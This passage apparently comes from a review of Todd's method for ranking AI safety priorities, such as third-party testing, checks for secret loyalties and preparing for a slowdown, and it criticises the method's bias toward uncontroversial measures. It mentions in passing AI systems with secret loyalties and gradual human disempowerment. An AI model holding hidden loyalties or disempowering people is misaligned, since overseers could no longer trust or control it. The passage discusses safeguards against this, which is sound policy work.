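Todd looks for measures that help, or at least do little harm, according to many views, and then chooses the most neglected relative to their possible benefit. He gives extra weight to the most dangerous scenarios. His 11 resulting priorities include third-party testing, checks for secret loyalties and preparation for a slowdown. Gradual disempowerment falls under the eighth, which covers challenges after AI reaches human level, though he thinks preventing power concentration and slowing the fastest AI progress would also help with it.

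The method is attractive when so many assumptions are uncertain, but it is biased towards measures that nobody objects to. A strict cap on AI might be the best choice if several worrying assumptions are true, yet be ruled out because people who reject those assumptions think it harmful. Todd also relies on what people he respects agree on, and they may share the same mistakes. He does not claim that his list avoids this problem, and the last priority he gives is to improve the list itself, because "every intervention has drawbacks".
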